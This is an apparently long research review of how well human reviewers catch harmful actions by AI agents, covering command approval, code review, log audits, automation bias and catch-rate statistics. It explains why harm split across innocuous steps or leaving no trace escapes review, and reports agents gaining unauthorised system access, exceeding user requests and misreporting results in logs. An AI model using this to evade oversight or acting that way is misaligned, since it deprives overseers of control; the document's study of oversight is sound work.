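# Which Dangerous AI Actions Would Look Innocuous to a Competent Human Reviewer

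## What human review of an AI agent can and cannot show

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Organisations that use agents to write code, run experiments and talk to people often ask a person to check what the agents do. This check is a safeguard only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Even a competent reviewer, meaning someone who understands the field and makes an honest effort, misses some harmful actions because nothing about them looks wrong when they are checked. How many the reviewer misses depends on the kind of harm, what the reviewer gets to see and how rare harmful actions are among the agent's other actions.

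Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the term "agent" has no settled definition yet. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* offers a working definition of an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In its example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the expense through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge as too high, Claude may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Someone who reads only the final claim sees very little of these steps.

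### The forms of review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. By that paper's standard, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person who watches but cannot recognise problems adds nothing. Review is the part of oversight in which a person examines a particular piece of the agent's work and decides whether to accept it.

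The most direct form of human review is approving single commands. A coding agent shows the user a command before running it and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. This is one kind of step-by-step review, in which a human checks each of an agent's actions before or after it happens. The reviewer sees the exact action but little of its purpose. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions, so its coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. A plan shows the purpose better, but it describes actions that the agent has not yet taken.

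A code reviewer reads the lines that an agent has added and removed, then decides whether to accept them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, reports complaints that AI-written changes are harder to review because they look clean and polished, and that they come without a rationale because no human formed the intention behind them. So the reviewer has to work out both what the code is meant to do and whether it does it.

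Many users judge an agent's finished result without reviewing the steps that produced it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, most of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The result also may not show what the agent did along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. Their examples of what an agent might do include silently deleting files and making private data public, neither of which has to leave a trace in the finished work.

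When an agent takes too many actions for anyone to read, a monitoring program can check them and alert a person when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as "on the loop", handling exceptions, rather than "in the loop", approving each decision, or "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. The person on the loop depends on the program to flag bad actions, which requires some signal that distinguishes them from merely unusual ones. A harmful action that looks entirely ordinary triggers no alert, so this reviewer never sees it.

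Log audits come last, days or months after the agent has acted. Someone reads the record of what the agent did, or searches it with another program. An auditor can compare two actions that happened hours apart and find out what they led to, which a reviewer approving a command cannot do, but by then the harm may have happened.

### Four reasons why a harmful action passes

A reviewer overlooks an action when its danger is visible in the material but the reviewer doesn't notice it. Similarly, a tenant might skim page four of a lease and sign without noticing that the rent doubles after six months, even though this is stated there in ordinary type.

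Sometimes a reviewer also notices the action but explains it away, just as a neighbour might watch two thieves carry a television out of the house next door and assume it needs repair.

Some actions do harm only as part of a sequence or when added together. For example, two doctors may prescribe a patient different medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. A pharmacist who checks only one of the prescriptions will correctly find nothing wrong with it.

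Inspection can't detect a harmful action when nothing the reviewer can read reveals the harm. For example, a locksmith could fit a new lock to a front door and keep a copy of the key. Neither the owner nor a hired expert would discover the copy by taking the lock apart, because the lock itself has no defect.

Only the lease mistake was a failure of attention. The danger is plain once someone points the tenant to page four, so more time or a night's sleep might have prevented it. The theft, the prescriptions and the copied key looked innocuous even to people who were paying attention. Looking harder would have helped little, because they needed information they didn't have. The neighbour needed to telephone the family, the pharmacist needed to see the other prescription, and the owner needed evidence from somewhere other than the lock.

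One rough way to sort these failures is to show a rested reviewer the same material, point to the action and ask whether it is harmful. If the reviewer says yes, the first reviewer probably overlooked it. The method is imperfect because pointing to an action also raises suspicion, which may lead the second reviewer to reject an innocent explanation that the first one noticed and believed.

### Catch rates, false alarms and rare harm

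The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets pass. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all the agent's actions that are harmful before review.

In a hypothetical case, an agent performs 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The reviewer flags 40% of the harmful actions and 3% of the harmless ones.

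| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 300 | about 9,690 | 9,990 |

Of the reviewer's roughly 304 stops, 4 are justified, or one in 76. The reviewer will learn from experience that suspicions are nearly always unfounded. Approval is also weak evidence that an action is safe. One action in 1,000 was harmful before the review, and about one in 1,600 of the approved actions still is. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because this reviewer decides correctly 96.9% of the time, while a person who approved everything unread would be correct 99.9% of the time.

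With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of stopped actions that are really harmful is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which here comes to 1.3%. The base rate drives the result. If one action in ten were harmful, the same reviewer would stop 400 harmful actions and 270 harmless ones, and 60% of the stops would be right.

A reviewer can always catch more by being more suspicious, at a price. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from that person's readiness to raise the alarm. The ability, or sensitivity, is

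*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 3% becomes −1.88. The invented reviewer has a *d′* of about 1.63. Suppose this person becomes stricter without becoming any more able, and the catch rate rises to 80%. On the bell-curve model the false alarm rate then rises to about 22%, and the reviewer halts some 2,160 harmless actions in order to catch 8 harmful ones. A test that counts only the catches would record a large improvement.

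AI reviewers face this trade-off too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a trial in which several AI models reviewed scientific code that contained both deliberately inserted defects and sound changes. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of 47, also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes.

"Looks innocuous" can also be defined more exactly as a *d′* of zero, meaning that the reviewer cannot tell the harmful action from the harmless ones around it. The catch rate then equals the false alarm rate, so the invented reviewer would stop such an action 3% of the time, by chance.

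### Why many steps can help, and why they often do not

Harm that takes several steps gives the reviewer several chances to catch it. Suppose a plan needs five harmful steps and the reviewer has an independent 15% chance of catching each one. The chance that all five pass is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so a reviewer who misses 85% of single steps would still interrupt the plan more often than not. With ten steps, the reviewer would interrupt it about 80% of the time. False alarms accumulate in the same way. During a harmless task of 50 steps, a 3% false alarm rate per step produces at least one needless stop 78% of the time, which gives a busy user good reason to review less strictly.

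Independence means that missing one step does not change the chance of catching the next, but there are several reasons to doubt that it holds. A reviewer who has explained away the first step can fit later steps into the same explanation. One who does not understand the system at step one will probably not understand it at step four. Reviewers also tire. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a test with 1,053 paid testers, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some faults are also harder to catch than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), catch rates for hidden code faults ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

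Two reviewers with the same average chance of catching a harmful step can miss very different shares of harmful plans. Suppose a plan has five harmful steps. A reviewer who has an independent 15% chance of catching each step will miss all five 44% of the time. A reviewer who catches every harmful step in the 15% of plans that touch a familiar system, and none in the rest, also catches 15% of steps on average but misses all five 85% of the time. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere between these figures. If each step is harmless in isolation, a longer plan only gives the reviewer more chances to stop it by luck, unless the reviewer can see the steps together.

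### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough, lowers catch rates in practice. The classic account of the underlying problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automated the controls because a machine did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to make sure that the machine was doing it properly.

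Bainbridge doubted that anyone could monitor an automated system effectively. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Operators also stop monitoring closely once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but someone has to notice when it fails. Even an alert person has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" if the computer decides faster and takes more into account, because the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

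Reviewing an agent that does no harm in 9,990 of 10,000 actions is much like watching Bainbridge's quiet display. A user who approves commands must at least respond to each one, but a keystroke, like a number written in a log, is weak evidence of thought. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and add that people who delegate work for long enough lose the skills they need to review it. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation.

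In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Approving an agent's harmful command would be an error of commission. In one of the studies, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another study, people were more likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view, as reviewers of an agent's commands almost always do.

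The evidence is more mixed than the mammogram figures suggest. Romeo and Conti also describe three studies that found no general deference to the machine. In one of them, people followed advice selectively, when it matched stereotypes they already held. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and where studies of that kind did find the bias, it was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. Laboratory studies of paid volunteers judging matters they know little about therefore probably overstate the problem for a competent reviewer, but the radiologists' results show that expertise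 does not reliably prevent it. Automation bias mainly explains why people overlook things or accept a convenient explanation, so a reviewer without it would still approve a dangerous action that looks innocuous, as in the example of the locksmith's lock.

### Planted faults and known incidents

Researchers can measure a catch rate properly only if they know how many harmful actions there were, so they usually plant them. The astrophysics benchmark contained 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes, so the researchers could calculate both catches and false alarms. They could also check the reasons for a rejection. Their chosen AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defects, 44 of them for the planted fault, and the other two look more like luck. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, during ordinary work, so that a missed one is a sign that a reviewer's judgement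 has slipped.

Experiments with planted faults take place in an artificial setting. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers simulated the AI's suggestions, which were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. Frequent faults may keep people more alert than they would be at work, while knowing that no patient or customer will suffer may make them less careful. The tests also leave out any kind of harm that their designers did not think of.

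Real incidents have real stakes and show that a failure is possible outside the laboratory, but they don't show how many failures occurred, because a list of incidents includes only those that someone found. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber security evaluations, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

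That omission was an accident of searching, and a later search could correct it, but no search of a log can find harm that left no trace there. The list of known incidents is therefore skewed towards the harm that was easiest to recognise, and probably understates how common the most innocuous-looking actions are. A test with planted actions can include these, since whoever planted them knows where they are.

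## Approving an agent's commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. That month Anthropic announced that auto mode would replace this default. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode, and manual approval is an option. To justify the change, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command when they approve commands one at a time.

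### A dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment made only for the study, not on their own projects. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

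Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who met the dangerous command late may also have been less careful from the start, because a tester who approves everything unread reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads.

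### What the tester adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. These counts and the totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
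| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers' catch rate was only 13.6%, so they could have added little to what the classifier caught, but they added even less than that rate suggests. If their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused 6, or about 5%. If each tester counts as a separate trial, chance alone would produce a number this low less than one time in a hundred. The most likely reason is that some commands looked less alarming than others to both people and the classifier. Anthropic did not publish results for each command, so a few hard commands that many testers saw could also account for the pattern.

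The testers in the table had to answer every prompt. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

### Approval in everyday use

People who use Claude Code for their own work approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the rate at 93% and blamed approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Neither rate proves this. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read plans, and this contrast is better evidence of approval fatigue. But many of them may have wanted a different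 design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans.

The 3% of prompts that users refuse is roughly their false alarm rate, since nearly all prompts are presumably harmless. Testers who had answered 50 prompts caught about 5% of the dangerous commands. If they also refused about 3% of harmless commands, they could barely tell a plainly dangerous command from a routine one. The two figures come from different people doing different work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

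Many users have stopped reviewing some or all commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they had nearly the same effect. About 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

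Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a service's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these sessions had all been flagged, the percentages do not show how common such harm is overall. Users had also chosen their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

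Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve without reading closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. People may well overstate how careful they are in a survey, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

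Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action. Some 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

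Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They controlled for this because they suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have no record to check later.

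### What the 13.6% measures

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were plainly dangerous. Most of the testers who approved one presumably overlooked the danger and would have recognised it if someone had pointed to the command. The result therefore measures attention. It does not show how often a careful reviewer would approve a dangerous command that looked innocuous, although a reviewer who misses obvious dangers is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

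Even a careful reader would miss the danger in some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Approval prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A command that runs a script can look routine whatever the script contains, so a reviewer might find a problem by opening the script but not by reading the prompt more closely.

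Another objection is that the testers had no stake in the code. People might read more carefully when a mistake could destroy their own work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and ordinary users do not have that pressure to keep them alert.

Another experiment suggests that the lack of a stake is not the whole explanation, because its participants had nothing at stake either and had a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually stopped 59.6% of those 7, and wrongly stopped about 6% of the 11 actions that the task required. But they had only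 18 prompts to answer, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers were reviewing technical commands, only one of which was dangerous.

Yan's participants also approved some of the 7 actions much more often than others. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, and 35% approved reading the user's private messages. But 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, close to the 94% approval rate for required actions. Many of them may not have minded the call, since it would do little harm. They would presumably approve a harmful action just as often if it looked equally helpful.

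Asking people to decide in advance did not help. Another 35 participants first chose, for each of four kinds of action, whether to always allow it, never allow it or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When the agent then asked them about actions that went too far, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among the people who were asked about every action. Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had.

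Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier at the time. It had also designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of those. The 89% may therefore overstate the classifier's performance. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. That version missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a mistake a person might also make.

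Employees refused some of those 52 actions, but others were discovered only afterwards. The collection cannot show how often people catch such actions, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. It does show that people sometimes stop an agent when the work is their own. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. That advice assumes that people concentrate when they know the stakes are high. The August experiment does not show whether they do, because its testers had no reason to think that any particular command mattered.

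The software developer and blogger Simon Willison agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The table above supports his concern, since the testers approved 110 of those 116 commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely solved the problem of hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

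### Errors in the log of a finished task

A reviewer has more time when reading the log after the agent has finished than when answering prompts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites for its user and shows a running log of its steps with screenshots. Its errors were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to cause harm.

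In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but there were only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

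In the second study, participants saw the agent's answer with one of three summaries of the log and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still consult the full log, and sometimes did. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried one of them out badly.

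The third study compared the original log with a new display that combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each answer. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new display, which is no meaningful difference. According to counts derived from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and the slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

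People did correctly identify errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The display also seems to have made them more confident when they were mistaken. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, although with so few people the true effect could be close to zero or very large. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed, because the researchers had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the log was wrong.

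These participants caught 54% of the errors, four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They knew their job was to judge whether the answer was right, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. Attention evidently helps a lot, but even with several minutes, the full log and a web browser, they missed nearly half of the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

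### How developers supervise agents in practice

Outside experiments, few developers seem to give an agent's log that much attention. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who looked at the log mostly glanced over it. When they suspected trouble, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run.

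Besides relying on tests, the developers used three other shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. If this is common, the 39% rejection rate for plans is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent can depart from a plan that its user has read closely. The developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but such agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

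Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Others matched their effort to the stakes and let an agent run freely on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could read everything the agents produced.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip watching. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run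 a risky or destructive command. Most of these developers would have little reason to step in if an agent did the task well but caused harm along the way.

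## Finding hidden flaws in code

Someone who reviews an agent's code has more information than someone who approves its commands, because the reviewer can read every line and run the program. In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how much this helps. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, for the kind of software a gym might use. In each task, the agent wrote a single function, a part of a program that does one job, and the participant had to check it before handing it over.

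The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, a fault that passes the available automatic checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained why. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not prove that the code was correct.

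One of the silent defects was in a function that calculated each member's bill. It added up charges but ignored refunds, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund still had a total of $50. Of the 12 participants who faced this defect, 9 fixed it. Another function was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and the next starting at ten. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed this defect.

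Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes, so asking these participants how sure they were would have done very little to identify missed defects. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped more. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task they got right.

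### Why the extra checks often failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but these extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. Five times, the participant saw this evidence but did not realise what it meant. Another four times, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it, so participants noticed slightly more defects than the 39% they fixed.

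To run a useful test, a participant first had to think of a way the code might fail. Testing the billing function with a cancelled charge would have shown nothing wrong, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault. One participant noticed that a task's example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the program was supposed to treat them alike, so they tried a mixture and the code failed.

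Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions did. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but more of the later checks were relevant to the task. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and became more careful. Reviewers at work rarely learn so quickly what they have missed, so the first-half rate is probably the better guide to everyday review.

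Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped the others find it. Participants also spent longer on the function that merged classes than on the billing function, an average of 8.7 minutes against 6.1, yet far fewer fixed its defect. Those who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. They may have been reading and thinking, but keystroke logs don't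 record either.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the pattern is real, people reviewing a reliable agent will rarely be in this more careful state, because the last piece of work they saw was nearly always correct.

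### Security flaws that nobody mentioned

Each silent defect in the gym tasks broke a listed requirement. Security flaws are often harder to find because the code does everything the task asked for. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, including some who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers have shifted from thinking about security when they write code to thinking about it when they review it. A reviewer may therefore be the first person to consider whether the code is safe.

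Reviewers who aren't reminded about security often don't consider it either. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups.

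| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The only person in the first group who found the logged password worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake. Two security engineers who tried the review before the experiment found both flaws, so a specialist could see them in the code.

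Reviewers notice some flaws without a reminder because they have seen them before. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. One version inserted whatever the user typed directly into a database command. This allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types commands into a field meant for data. The other version accepted a negative amount, which gave the user an unfair advantage. Both flaws came from failing to check the user's input, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the first and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the second.

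Each version also contained an ordinary bug, which 49% of the first group and 56% of the second found, so carelessness does not explain the difference. People who spotted the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice. To find the negative amount, a reviewer had to work out how someone might misuse the program.

Developers can miss serious security flaws even in software that handles money. *Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 35 developers of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. The study used Solana, a blockchain where one flaw had already cost $325 million. The developers reviewed three files, each with a different type of serious flaw, and typically took about 50 minutes. The researchers did not mention security. Seven developers found at least one of the flaws. The other 28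 found none, and one of them explained that nobody had asked for a security audit.

Developers could know about a type of flaw and still miss it. The code in one file did not check that an item's owner had approved its sale. Of the 35 developers, 25 said they were fairly or completely confident that they could explain and prevent this type of flaw, but only 4 found it. Most of the developers were young and many were freelancers, so auditors who specialise in smart contracts would probably do better.

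After reading each file, the developers also decided whether it was ready for release. They refused to release the file in 32 of 105 decisions, but only 9 of those refusals came from someone who had found the planted security flaw. Counting every refusal as a catch would give a catch rate of 30%, about three times the share of reviews that found the flaw. A refusal for another reason delays the release, but the author might fix only that problem and send the file back with the flaw still in it.

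Andreina and colleagues used an automatic tool to check 6,324 contracts in use for one of the three flaws. They found it in only 14, though they had expected many flawed contracts. They attribute this mainly to Anchor, a set of programming tools that builds in some of the necessary security checks and is used by more than 88% of Solana contracts. Weak review does less damage where tools prevent mistakes, but Anchor only helps with the types of mistake its designers foresaw.

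### What helps reviewers find more

In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who were told to look for security flaws found far more of them. Braz and colleagues describe these reviewers, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Reviewers without the instruction caught 12% of the flaws they could have caught, and those with it caught 54%, or about four and a half times as many. Each person did only one review, so the experiment does not show whether the instruction would still work after a hundred reviews. The people approving commands in Anthropic's experiment became less careful well before that point.

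A specific warning also helped, but many reviewers still missed the vulnerability. After the first review in the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type or location. In the second review, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative amount did. These 20 could evidently recognise the flaw but had overlooked it at first. The other 60 missed it again with every relevant line in front of them. Some may still have overlooked it, and eight of those who missed the negative amount said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

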